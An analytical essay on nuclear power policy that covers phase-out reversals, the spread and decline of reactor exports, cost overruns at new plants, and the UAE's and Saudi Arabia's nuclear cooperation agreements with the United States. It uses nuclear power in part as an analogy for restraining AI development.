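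The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* explains that the purchase is risky because only two reactors, and possibly a third, may be fit to run for longer, while the state would also pay to dismantle the others. The remaining reactors have meanwhile become valuable. Wholesale electricity averaged €174 per megawatt-hour in October 2026. The state guarantees Doel 4 and Tihange 3 a little over €90 and receives the difference when prices are higher. Delay therefore hurts both the government and Engie, but high prices also make it harder to agree on what the plants are worth.

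Other countries changed course at about the same time. South Korea and Sweden elected governments that favoured new reactors in 2022. World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear* reports that Denmark's parliament approved its study in the same month as the Belgian repeal. The Swiss and Italian governments sent bills to their parliaments later that year. All of these countries were hit by the rise in gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany closed its last reactors in the middle of this period, but that does not seem to have slowed the others.

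### Nuclear power as a resisted temptation

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, sees a more hopeful precedent in this history. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote its case study, counts nuclear power as a technology that many countries resisted despite the large benefits it offered. He includes countries that banned it, such as Italy, and countries where regulation made new plants too expensive, especially the United States. No treaty required them to hold back. On his reading, enough governments did so for their own reasons to slow the technology down, so it matters little whether they copied one another.

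Heninger estimates what the United States gave up. He puts the cost of new American nuclear power at $150 per megawatt-hour, 80 percent of it for construction. At South Korea's construction costs, which are about a quarter of America's, the total would fall to $60. He concludes that under better regulation nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours (TWh), the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 deaths from air pollution.

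But the estimate also shows that utilities had little to gain from building the plants, so declining to build them took little restraint. Cheap gas had replaced much of America's coal by 2022, and Heninger finds almost no direct saving from replacing gas with nuclear power. The remaining benefits, cleaner air and about $20 billion a year in avoided climate damage, go to the public rather than to a reactor's owner.

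The decline in nuclear power's share of the world's electricity supports Heninger less than it first seems to. The share peaked at about 17.5 percent in 1996 and had fallen to about 9 percent by 2024, but reactors produced somewhat more electricity in 2024 than in 1996. Their share fell because output from all other sources grew about two and a half times.

To keep its 1996 share, nuclear power would have had to produce about 2,700 TWh more in 2024 than it did. Germany and the nine countries in the table closed or abandoned reactors that could have produced roughly 350 TWh a year, only about an eighth of that gap. About half of the 350 TWh would have come from Germany. The estimate excludes reactors that Italy or Austria might have built later, but includes several that closed because they were losing money.

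### Why few new countries adopted it

Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, tried to explain the rest of the gap. They studied 79 countries that had expressed interest in nuclear power and now have a large enough grid for it, recording when each connected its first sizable commercial reactor between 1950 and 2018. Only China, Pakistan and Romania connected their first between 1990 and 2010. The researchers then estimated how a country's circumstances changed its odds of connecting a first reactor in a given year.

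Rapid growth in electricity demand multiplied the odds more than tenfold, so a country with a 1 percent chance in a given year would then have about a 9 percent chance. Heavy dependence on imported fuel tripled the odds, and a much larger economy doubled them. A foreign policy close to that of the United States, a major supplier, raised them by about half, while opening the electricity market to competition halved them. Accidents had a minor effect.

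Brutschin and colleagues conclude that nuclear power stopped spreading to new countries because few suitable ones were left. By the 1980s it had reached nearly all the rich and Soviet-allied countries where demand was growing fast. The exceptions were fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway, which had little need for it, and Turkey, where political instability had derailed several attempts to introduce it. Most other countries lacked the money, skills or demand.

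The study's evidence on accidents is weaker than its evidence on demand. Brutschin and colleagues looked for an accident's effect only in the same year and the next two, but their main measure is connection to the grid, which comes years after a government commits to building a reactor. If a country dropped its plans in 1986, the effect on grid connections would show up in the 1990s. They also ran their analysis on construction starts, which partly answers this objection. The earlier studies they review disagree, and two found that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced construction. The study covers only first reactors, so it cannot explain why countries that already had reactors closed them.

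Combining this research with the national cases gives four reasons for a lack of reactors, which call for different evidence:

| Reason | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate restraint | The state stops a plant that its owner wants to run | Austria in 1978, Germany after 2011 |
| High cost | Nobody builds although the law allows it | United States since the 1980s |
| Weak demand | Plans shrink along with forecasts of electricity use | Part of the reason for Spain's halt in 1984 |
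| Limited state capacity | The government wants a plant but cannot get one built | Turkey for several decades |

When regulation raises the cost of reactors, it is hard to tell whether a country stopped building them out of restraint or because of cost. Heninger reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction. He is unsure whether opponents of nuclear power intended this or whether the regulator had no incentive to get plants built. If it was unintended, the American case shows that a technology can stall without anyone deciding to give it up.

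The comparison between nuclear power and AI is also limited because AI can earn money sooner. In a discussion of Heninger's essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a commenter objected that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and may recover its costs a few years later. A reactor can take a decade to build before it earns anything. Governments would therefore find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than they did for rules on reactors.

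### Sweden after the phase-out

Sweden's reactors faced little cost pressure while the country had a phase-out policy, and more after the policy ended. All three options in the 1980 referendum would eventually have ended nuclear power, but the winning policy let utilities finish the reactors they had planned. Six of the country's twelve reactors entered service after the vote. Only the two at Barsebäck closed before parliament allowed replacements in 2010. *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, reports that the owners of the other ten had added about 1,600 MW to their capacity by 2014, more than the 1,200 MW lost at Barsebäck.

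Four reactors then closed between 2016 and 2020, when no law required it. That made twice as many closures in the decade after the phase-out ended as in the thirty years it lasted. The owners blamed low electricity prices, the cost of safety improvements and a special tax on nuclear capacity. The tax was a political choice, so these closures were not purely commercial.

Permission to build has not produced any reactors either. Nobody has started building one since 2010, and the utility Fortum concluded in 2025 that a new plant would not be profitable on market revenue alone. The state is now taking on much of the risk. The government announced in the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden takes next major step towards new nuclear power* (2026) that it would own 60 percent of Videberg Kraft, which plans three small reactors next to the existing Ringhals plant. It may put more than 34 billion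 kronor (about $3.6 billion) into the company during construction, and it has budgeted for loans and a 40-year price guarantee for new reactors.

Investors also fear another change of policy. A government inquiry proposed in June 2026 that owners should have a right to compensation if politicians cancel a reactor before it starts operating. The risk of a policy change looked smaller by the end of November, when the Centre party abandoned its campaign pledge to support a Social Democratic government and joined the centre-right instead. According to *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026), the four parties agreed to continue expanding nuclear power. One application now before the government is for two large reactors at Barsebäck, though the company that owns the land says it has no plans to make the site available.

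## Who sells reactors after the decline of Western suppliers

In the early 1970s American companies sold most of the reactors that non-communist countries bought abroad. Russia now sells most exported reactors, and about half of the world's nuclear capacity under construction is in China. Fatih Birol, who heads the International Energy Agency, said in 2022 that advanced economies "have lost market leadership", NBC New York reported. The American nuclear industry has long complained that strict export rules drive customers to its competitors. If so, rivals exploited Western restraint. But rivals also gain for reasons unrelated to restraint, as when a supplier becomes too expensive or runs out of work at home.

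### Market shares since 1970

According to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), American companies made 86 percent of the "free world's" reactor exports in 1970–1973 and less than half in 1974–1979. These figures exclude Soviet sales to allied countries, so they don't show how far back Russia's export business goes.

| Period | What the figures count | American share | Other suppliers |
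|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973 | Free-world exports | 86% | Western Europe and Canada |
| 1974–1979 | Free-world exports | Under 50% | Western Europe and Canada |
| 1990s | Exported reactors that began construction, about 11 | 2 reactors | Canada 5, France 2, Russia 1, China 1 |
| 2016–2025 | Exported reactors that began construction, about 23 | None | Russia 19, France 2, China 2 |

The Russian figure for the last decade comes from Aris (2026), *Russia and China dominate global nuclear power construction*. The other counts in the last two rows are approximate because some reactors combine one country's design with another's equipment.

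Canada led the small reactor export market of the 1990s, after the United States and before Russia and China. The whole industry had shrunk by then. Builders started about 19 reactors a year from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, but only a few a year in the 1990s, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*.

People more often quote figures that include reactors countries build for themselves. IEA's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025) counts 52 reactors that began construction from 2017 to 2024, of which 25 had Chinese designs and 23 Russian. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts the two countries' combined share over the past decade at 94 percent. Nearly all the Chinese reactors are in China, which has exported power reactors only to Pakistan. The 94 percent therefore mostly reflects who still builds reactors,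 and is a weaker guide to who wins foreign customers.

### How a reactor sale ties the buyer to the seller

A reactor takes up to a decade to build and may run for sixty years, so the buyer is also choosing a long-term partner. The buyer's and seller's governments usually sign an agreement first, and then the project needs financing.

The interest rate can matter as much as the price of the reactor. Suppose a plant costs $2 billion a year to build over ten years and then produces 35 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. At 3 percent interest, the debt reaches $22.9 billion by the time the plant opens, and repaying it over 20 years adds 4.4 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. At 8 percent, the debt reaches $29 billion and adds 8.4 cents. A government that lends at a low rate can therefore beat a competitor whose reactor costs less to build. Russia is lending Egypt $25 billion at 3 percent for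 four reactors at El Dabaa, and Bangladesh 90 percent of the cost of two at Rooppur.

The United States once sold reactors in the same way. By 1980 its Export-Import Bank had allocated $4.3 billion for reactor exports to developing countries, according to Multinational Monitor (1980). South Korea received $2.4 billion of this and Taiwan $900 million.

After the loan, fuel ties the buyer most strongly to the seller. Manufacturers design fuel assemblies for a particular type of reactor, so a new supplier has to design a matching assembly, test it in the reactor for several years and satisfy the regulator. Ukraine first tried American-made fuel in one of its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005, but stopped buying Russian fuel only after the 2022 invasion. The seller also trains the first operators, often at a similar plant in its own country, and provides spare parts and engineers for major repairs.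 It may also take back used fuel, so the buyer doesn't have to store it.

### The Akkuyu plant in Turkey

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, is building four 1,200-megawatt reactors at Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, under a 2010 agreement between the two governments. The Bulgarian business site Money.bg, in *Турция влиза в ядрения клуб с руска помощ* (2026), puts the cost at about $20 billion. Russia is financing the whole project, owns the plant and will operate it. Rosatom has been trying to sell a stake of up to 49 percent to other investors, but will keep control.

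Turkey promised to buy electricity instead of borrowing money. For each reactor's first 15 years, it will buy 70 percent of the output of the first two reactors and 30 percent of the output of the other two, at an average of 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. This amounts to half of the roughly 35 TWh the plant should produce each year, and will cost about $2.2 billion a year, or $32 billion over the whole period. After that, Turkey receives a fifth of the plant's profits. Russia bears the risk of delays and cost overruns, but it also controls a plant that will supply a tenth of Turkey's electricity.

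In 2022 the German company Siemens Energy refused to deliver equipment that connects the Akkuyu plant to the grid, citing European sanctions over the war in Ukraine. After nearly two years, Rosatom ordered replacements from China, and builders had to tear down and rebuild the structure meant to hold the German equipment. The Chinese supplier gained an order because a European one held back, a clear though small case of exploitation. The refusal also helped delay the plant, which Turkey had hoped to open in 2023. In June 2026 Rosatom planned to load fuel into the first reactor that autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026). In September Turkey's energy minister said the reactor would start operating by the end of the year, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *First Unit of Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant To Start Operating* (2026).

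### How China became a supplier

China began building its first large imported reactors, from France, in 1987. It later bought reactors from Canada and Russia. Chinese engineers gradually turned the French design into a series of their own, which led to the Hualong One. By early 2026, six of these were running in China and two in Pakistan, according to Chinascope. Most of the reactors China started in 2025 use the same design.

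In 2007, the American company Westinghouse beat French and Russian competitors to sell China four of its new AP1000 reactors. The deal also required Westinghouse to hand over the technology. China has since developed its own version, the CAP1000 (CleanTechnica, *These 5 Countries Have 71% of World’s Nuclear Power Capacity*, 2025), and no longer needs to buy the original.

Other competitors also started with American technology. France built its fleet with a licence from Westinghouse, West German manufacturers began with American licences, and South Korea developed its reactors from an American design. The GAO recognized in 1980 that sales of American technology had helped foreign companies first to capture their home markets and then to compete abroad. The United States might have kept its lead for longer by withholding more technology, though buyers could then have turned to one another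 for it.

### How much of the decline was restraint

The timing makes it hard to blame American non-proliferation policy for the fall in the country's share of reactor exports. The GAO reported in 1977 that the United States had received 85 percent of export orders through 1972 and 42 percent in the following three years. The share had therefore already fallen a long way by the time President Ford held back reprocessing in October 1976 and Congress passed the Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. In 1980 the GAO found "little evidence" that the Act had caused any lost sales, although it could not determine the Act's effect on competitiveness.

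American policy did contribute to two earlier losses. In 1975–1977 the United States refused to export enrichment technology and insisted on a say over reprocessing, and the GAO found that these conditions were part of why it lost orders in Brazil and Iran. West Germany won the Brazilian contract by including the sensitive technology, and also sold reactors to Iran. It exploited American restraint but gained little. Brazil planned up to eight German reactors and has finished one, which opened in 2000. Iran abandoned its half-built German reactors after the 1979 revolution.

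Export rules probably lost American suppliers more orders in China. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985 but did not bring it into force until 1998, largely because China had been helping Pakistan and others with sensitive technology. American companies could not sell reactors there during that time, while France, Canada and Russia all won orders. Five of the roughly eleven exported reactors that began construction in the 1990s were in China, so the delay closed nearly half the market to American suppliers. The restriction did achieve something, because China promised in 1997 to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran in order to get the agreement into force. It also did not shut Westinghouse out permanently, since the company won its Chinese order nine years after the restriction ended.

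American companies still complain about export approvals. The law firm Pillsbury found that the Department of Energy took from six months to well over a year to approve exports of nuclear technology and technical help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually took a year or more to review a first export of reactors or fuel. In *U.S. Firms at ‘Serious Disadvantage’ to Compete in Global Nuclear Energy Market*, J. Bradley Fewell, a lawyer at the American utility Exelon, said that customers "avoid export regimes that are difficult or unreliable". Exelon and the rest of the industry had an interest in looser rules. A year is short compared with the time it takes to build a reactor, but uncertainty about approval could decide a close contest between suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* adds that American exporters lack the government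 protection against accident claims that some foreign competitors have.

Falling demand did far more damage. In 1975 the rich countries of the OECD expected to have 2,079 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000. By 1982 they expected 455 GW, according to *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad* (1984), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The world had only 420 GW in 2025. Manufacturers had prepared for the 1975 forecast, but the Office expected them to compete for between one and six export orders a year in the mid-1980s. It named West Germany, France, Japan and perhaps Canada as America's main competitors. It did not name the Soviet Union, and it mentioned China only as a possible customer. So the countries that were best placed to gain from an American withdrawal do not lead the market today.

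France is the strongest evidence against restraint as the main cause of Western suppliers' decline. It never gave up reactors or reprocessing, its government supported exports, and in the early 1980s its builders needed about half as much labour per kilowatt as American builders. It still began no reactor at home between 1991 and 2007, because it already had enough. Its industry then suffered the same delays as the American one.

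The United States tried to resume building reactors after Congress offered new subsidies in 2005. Utilities applied to build 28 but put 24 on hold because electricity demand stayed low, according to Physics Today's *As its renaissance recedes, US nuclear industry looks abroad*. They later abandoned two of the other four, in South Carolina, after overruns that helped bankrupt Westinghouse in 2017.

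Restraint did contribute to the decline of Western suppliers in Germany. Siemens, which had built all the German reactors running in 2011, announced that September that it would leave the nuclear business, citing the position German society and politicians had taken on nuclear power. It had planned a joint venture with Rosatom two years earlier, so Rosatom lost a partner as well as a possible competitor.

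These cases suggest that suppliers lost some orders, mainly in Brazil, Iran and China, because of Western restraint, but that weak demand and high costs explain most of the decline. Russia benefited from the lack of competition in the 2010s, but a customer like Bangladesh would probably have struggled to finance a Western reactor even without export rules.

### Lost sales and influence over the rules

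In 1976 the GAO argued that the United States would have its best chance to promote its nonproliferation policies if it continued to dominate nuclear sales. A seller can attach conditions to its fuel and reactors, and can threaten to withhold supplies later. A buyer also tends to adopt the safety codes of the country that designed its reactor, and may send its inspectors there for training. If another country makes the sale, the would-be seller loses these opportunities.

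The deal with Brazil supports the argument, because the supplier that lost the order also lost control over what was sold with it. Pakistan is a clearer case. In 1992 the main nuclear exporters agreed not to sell reactors to countries that, like Pakistan, keep some of their nuclear plants closed to international inspectors. China joined the group in 2004 and has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, saying it had promised them before it joined. Most other members do not accept that explanation for the newer reactors, but they cannot stop a supplier that provides its own technology and loans.

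Fear of losing influence also changed American policy. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that this was part of the reason President Reagan dropped Carter's broad denials and presented the United States as a reliable supplier to countries it trusted. It warned that strict conditions might push customers to build their own industries or to buy from new suppliers such as Argentina and India. Neither country has exported a power reactor since, so the main competition came from other countries.

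But the rules survived the fall in American sales. The American share of reactor exports had already dropped by half when GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) reported that more countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1978 and that interest in acquiring enrichment and reprocessing had declined. Weak demand for reactors may explain some of that decline, since a country with few reactors has little use for a fuel industry.

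A Russian sale can even reduce the risk of proliferation. Russia, which finished Iran's Bushehr plant in 2011, agreed to supply the plant's fuel and take it back after use, so the plutonium in the used fuel leaves Iran. The United States does not offer this to buyers of its power reactors because it has no permanent site for its own used fuel.

There is less evidence about safety rules, but a buyer with a strong regulator can impose its own safety requirements, as Finland did. When it ordered two Soviet reactors around 1970, it insisted that each have a Western-style containment building, which holds in radioactive steam after an accident. That Soviet model normally lacked one. A country building its first reactor without an experienced regulator would find it much harder to impose such requirements.

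Aris writes that Moscow and Beijing use nuclear exports to widen their influence, though selling a reactor may not secure the buyer's political loyalty. Turkey has stayed out of Western sanctions against Russia, but it also sold armed drones to Ukraine while Rosatom was building the Akkuyu plant. Brutschin and colleagues found that alignment with a supplier helps a country get its first reactor, so some of Russia's customers may already have been on good terms with it.

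Russia's role as a supplier of nuclear fuel also gives it influence over Western countries. It has 40 percent of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, according to the IEA. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed exceptions until the end of 2027, because its utilities could not replace all of it at once.

### The cost of starting again

In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that a gap of three to five years in reactor orders would add about a year to the next American project. After a gap of ten years or more, it expected the country to depend on foreign companies for some components and perhaps for the design. One supplier said his staff could settle a regulatory question with an afternoon of phone calls, but would need three or four months if they had to start over. An executive at an engineering firm thought the hardest thing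 to relearn would be managing "the thousands of decisions and tasks" in building and testing a plant.

The actual gap lasted more than thirty years. The IEA compares the first and latest cost estimates for the reactors that ended it with those for other recent projects, in 2023 dollars and leaving out interest:

| Plant | First estimate per kilowatt | Latest or final cost per kilowatt | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
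| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | $5,600 | $14,700 | Took about ten years |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | $3,300 | $7,200 | On the grid in 2022 instead of 2009 |
| Flamanville 3, France | $3,200 | $11,000 | Twelve years late |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | $8,700 | Almost $16,000 | Due in 2029–2031 instead of 2025 |
| Saeul 1 and 2, South Korea | About $2,100 | $2,700 | Two and five years late |

Costs at Vogtle rose by about $10 billion per reactor. The Korean plants were also late, but the companies building them had never stopped building reactors, and the plants' final cost was less than a fifth of Vogtle's.

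New designs, as well as lost skills, caused problems. Vogtle used the new AP1000, and the three European plants used the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), which was also new. China bought both designs at about the same time, when it had more reactors under construction than any other country. Its first AP1000 and first EPR each took about nine years, some four years longer than planned, so a new design can delay even a well-practised industry. Flamanville took 17 years, and much of the eight-year difference probably came from France's lost practice. The IEA says that Finland, France and Britain had built no reactors for 10 to 20 years and had to rebuild their industrial base and skills.

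Builders lose these skills whether a country stops on principle or because it has enough reactors, and in either case the country will struggle to start building again. A country that plans a pause could preserve some of the knowledge, for instance by keeping design teams and component makers at work, but this costs money and makes the pause look less final to everyone else.

### Recovery efforts in 2025 and 2026

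In May 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and to seek at least 20 new nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries. That October, the US government and the two Canadian companies that own Westinghouse announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors. Britain approved two more EPRs at Sizewell in July 2025, and Poland plans three AP1000s as its first nuclear plant.

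South Korea has so far been the most successful non-Russian exporter. In June 2025 its state-backed nuclear company signed a contract for two reactors at Dukovany in the Czech Republic, after the Czechs excluded Rosatom and Chinese bidders on security grounds. Westinghouse had tried to block Korean exports, arguing that they needed American permission because the Korean design contained American technology. The companies settled in January 2025 on terms that reportedly give Westinghouse a share of the work and fees from future sales. The United States thus kept some control over a competitor's exports decades after licensing the technology.

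Few of these plans have reached construction. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* lists 11 reactors that began construction in the first nine months of 2026. Five are in China, and two more have Russian designs, including one in Hungary, a member of the European Union. The other four are in India, South Korea and Canada. None is in the United States. China and Russia thus accounted for 7 of the 11, or 64 percent, compared with 94 percent over the past decade, though a single year could easily be atypical. In the IEA's rapid-growth scenario, designs from advanced economies would account for 40 percent of new large reactors by 2030.

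The Canadian project, at Darlington near Toronto, is the first of four 300-megawatt reactors from the American-Japanese company GE Vernova Hitachi. It is also the first American export to begin construction since Westinghouse's reactors in China. Small reactors are supposed to become cheaper as factories make more of them, but the early ones are expensive. Ontario has budgeted 20.9 billion Canadian dollars for the four, or roughly US$12,500 per kilowatt. That is not far below Vogtle's final cost per kilowatt, though the two figures do not cover quite the same items.

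## The United Arab Emirates renounces enrichment and reprocessing

In an agreement with the United States that entered into force in December 2009, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its own soil. Ten days later, the UAE chose South Korea to build four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi, which was South Korea's first reactor export order. The Korean design used American technology and parts, which American companies could export to the UAE only under such an agreement. The UAE secured a right to ask for new terms if the United States ever gave a neighbour a better deal, whereas President Carter had attached no condition when he deferred American reprocessing in 1977.

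### What a 123 agreement contains

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have an agreement with a foreign government before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. A buyer without nuclear weapons must open all its nuclear activities to international inspectors, keep American supplies out of weapons and military use, and guard nuclear material against theft. It also needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the supplied material or transfers it to another country. If it breaks these terms, the United States can stop cooperating and demand its goods back.

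The president sends each agreement to Congress, which has 90 days of session to review it. Unlike a treaty, an agreement does not need the approval of two thirds of the Senate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It takes effect unless both houses vote against it, and the president can veto that vote.

The usual consent rights cover only American supplies and whatever the buyer makes with them. A country that mined its own uranium and built its own centrifuges could enrich without breaking its agreement with the United States. Article 7 of the UAE's agreement closes this gap by banning enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the country, whatever the origin of the uranium or equipment. According to the official text and covering papers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), no American partner had accepted such an obligation in a 123 agreement before. The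 UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before it could receive any American nuclear exports. The protocol gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access, including to places a government has not declared.

American officials came to call these terms the gold standard, though some disliked the phrase. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, complained in 2012 that it made other U.S. nuclear agreements sound inadequate.

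### What the UAE gave up and what it received

The UAE had already announced in a 2008 policy paper that it would buy its fuel abroad. The Bush administration signed a first version of the agreement in January 2009, during its last week in office. The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to add the explicit ban, and the Obama administration signed the new version in May. The renunciation began as the UAE's own policy and became a legal obligation a year later.

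The UAE can't easily escape the ban on its own. If it violates the ban, the United States can end cooperation and take back what it supplied. Letting the agreement expire after 30 years wouldn't end the ban either, because Article 7 stays in force for as long as American material or equipment covered by the agreement remains in the country and is still usable. The Barakah reactors contain American components, so the ban could last for most of the century. But the two governments can amend it at any time by agreement. Article 12 also preserves the UAE's general right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the UAE promised not to use part of that right without conceding that it lacked it.

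The UAE gave up little in practice by renouncing enrichment and reprocessing. It had no plants for either, and four reactors are probably too few to justify building them. In 2012 it signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six foreign companies, including suppliers from France and Russia. In the agreement, the United States also promised to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply, but did not guarantee one.

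In return, the UAE got access to American technology and, through it, to the Korean reactors, which cost about $20 billion. The US Export-Import Bank lent $2 billion for American parts and services. The fourth reactor entered commercial operation in 2024, and the plant supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The UAE also gained trust, which it needed. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out in 2009 that for 25 years, until 2004, the country had been a vital transit point for parts Pakistan bought for its nuclear weapons programme. Given that history, a ban with inspections and penalties was more convincing than a promise to buy fuel on the open market. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* now presents the programme as a global model and calls it the "gold standard", the phrase Gottemoeller disliked.

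The UAE might have obtained its reactors with a weaker promise, since the Bush administration had been ready to sign an agreement without Article 7. It is less clear whether Congress would have allowed that agreement to take effect.

### The reopening clause

The clause is the last item in the Agreed Minute, an annex with the same legal force as the agreement. The United States confirms that the UAE's terms for nuclear cooperation "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask for full details of them and for talks on "the possibility of amending this Agreement so that the position described above is restored".

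This gives the UAE a right to information and consultation, although news reports often describe it as a right to the same deal. The United States could consult and then refuse, and the text gives the UAE no penalty to impose if it does. The UAE would still have good grounds to object, because the United States would have broken a written assurance.

The clause makes the UAE's renunciation look like a conditional commitment, but the condition depends only on what the United States allows other countries to do. Iran was already enriching uranium in 2009, and the UAE gave up enrichment anyway. If Saudi Arabia bought an enrichment plant from China, the UAE would gain nothing under the clause.

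The clause also gives Washington a reason to be strict with other countries. It works like a shop's promise to refund earlier customers if the price later falls, which makes every later discount more expensive for the shop. Suppose the United States values an agreement with Saudi Arabia at 10 and puts the danger from a Saudi enrichment plant at 7. It would gain 3 by allowing the plant. If there is also an even chance that the UAE would then claim the same freedom, creating another 7 points of danger, the expected danger rises by 3.5. The gain becomes a loss of 0.5, and the United States should refuse. It can also truthfully tell the Saudis that the UAE could claim any freedom they are given.

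American negotiators modelled the clause on one in their 1981 agreement with Egypt. The clause discourages Washington from offering a neighbour better terms only as long as Washington cares about losing the Emirates' renunciation too. Once Washington makes one exception, the clause helps it spread, because the Emirates can ask for the same terms.

### Who accepted the standard afterwards

In the seventeen years since President Obama told Congress that the agreement could "serve as a model for other countries in the region", none of them has adopted it.

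| Government | Outcome | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Accepted a binding ban; agreement in force since 2014 | Dependence on the United States for arms and nuclear supplies |
| Vietnam | Stated in a 2014 agreement that it intended to rely on foreign fuel, without a binding ban | Unwilling to sign away a right; had already chosen Russia and Japan as builders |
| Jordan | Refused, and never concluded an agreement | Its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its own uranium deposits |
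| South Korea | Signed an agreement in 2015 with neither a renunciation nor American consent to enrich or reprocess | Wanted treatment equal to Japan's; storage for used fuel was filling up |
| Saudi Arabia | Refused, and signed an agreement in 2026 with a path to enrichment | Its own uranium, and rivalry with Iran |

Taiwan is the only one that accepted, and the UAE's example probably had little influence on its decision. Taiwan had given up reprocessing under American pressure in the 1970s and still depended on American protection. Its decision fits what Cleary (2012) found about earlier American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*. Governments were most likely to give up these technologies if they considered their relationship with Washington vital and believed that making fuel would endanger it. Cleary found promises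 of fuel much less persuasive, because most countries could already buy it easily.

The United States compromised with Vietnam and South Korea within a few years, but its talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia stalled. The clause could help explain this difference, because it covers only the Middle East. But Washington had other reasons to be stricter there, including Iran's programme and Israel's objections, so the pattern can't show how much the clause contributed.

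### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has always been open about wanting to make its own nuclear fuel. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted "the full cycle", from mining uranium to enriching and using it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has also said that Saudi Arabia would have to get a nuclear weapon if Iran did. This makes a Saudi enrichment plant more worrying than a Korean one, even if its declared purpose is to make reactor fuel.

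President Biden's proposed deal would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and establish relations with Israel. The Trump administration dropped both requirements from the text. The United States and Saudi Arabia announced in November 2025 that they had completed negotiations, and they signed the agreement on 22 July 2026. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

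| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned | Possible, up to 20 percent uranium-235, after a two-year joint study |
| Reprocessing | Banned | Allowed, according to Reuters |
| Additional Protocol | Required before American exports | Not required |
| Inspections | IAEA, throughout the country | IAEA under its basic rules, plus a bilateral arrangement for sites of joint work |
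| Length | 30 years | 30 years |

Most of the Saudi terms come from Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The association, a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, opposes the deal. The 20 percent limit is well above what most power reactors need, and enriching uranium to that level takes roughly nine tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. Two side letters remain secret and probably contain more detail on enrichment. The study is meant to establish whether enrichment in the kingdom would make commercial sense. The text also confirms that the United States will support Saudi Arabia's decision to develop enrichment, according to the association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*.

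The day after the signing, Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material" and that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements in which the UAE and others recognized Israel. Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner* reported that his press secretary said that otherwise "the deal is off". The text Trump sent to Congress a month later contains neither condition.

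The agreement was still under review on 3 December 2026. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published that day by AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states, expected it to take effect later that month. The White House still insisted that cooperation would begin only once Saudi Arabia joined the Accords. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new Congress could obstruct the deal through oversight and budgets even after it took effect.

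The UAE now appears to have grounds to use its clause, but no Emirati official seems to have publicly asked to reopen the agreement. Citing the *New York Times*, the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reported in the summer that the UAE was demanding this, but ended its article by asking whether the UAE would actually do so. The government has good reasons to wait, since the Saudi deal may still collapse, the enrichment study will take two years, and Barakah runs well on imported fuel. The UAE could also use the clause to bargain for something it wants more than centrifuges.

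### Would insistence send buyers to Russia and China?

Supporters of the Saudi agreement argue that the kingdom was going to buy reactors anyway. In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, Jennifer Gordon, director of the think tank's nuclear energy programme, says the only question was whether Saudi Arabia would work with the United States and its allies or with Russia or China. She thinks American involvement will preserve US influence over the Saudi programme, partly because American companies would run any enrichment plant as a "black box", keeping the technology from the Saudis. Saudi officials have long said that the kingdom could turn to other suppliers.

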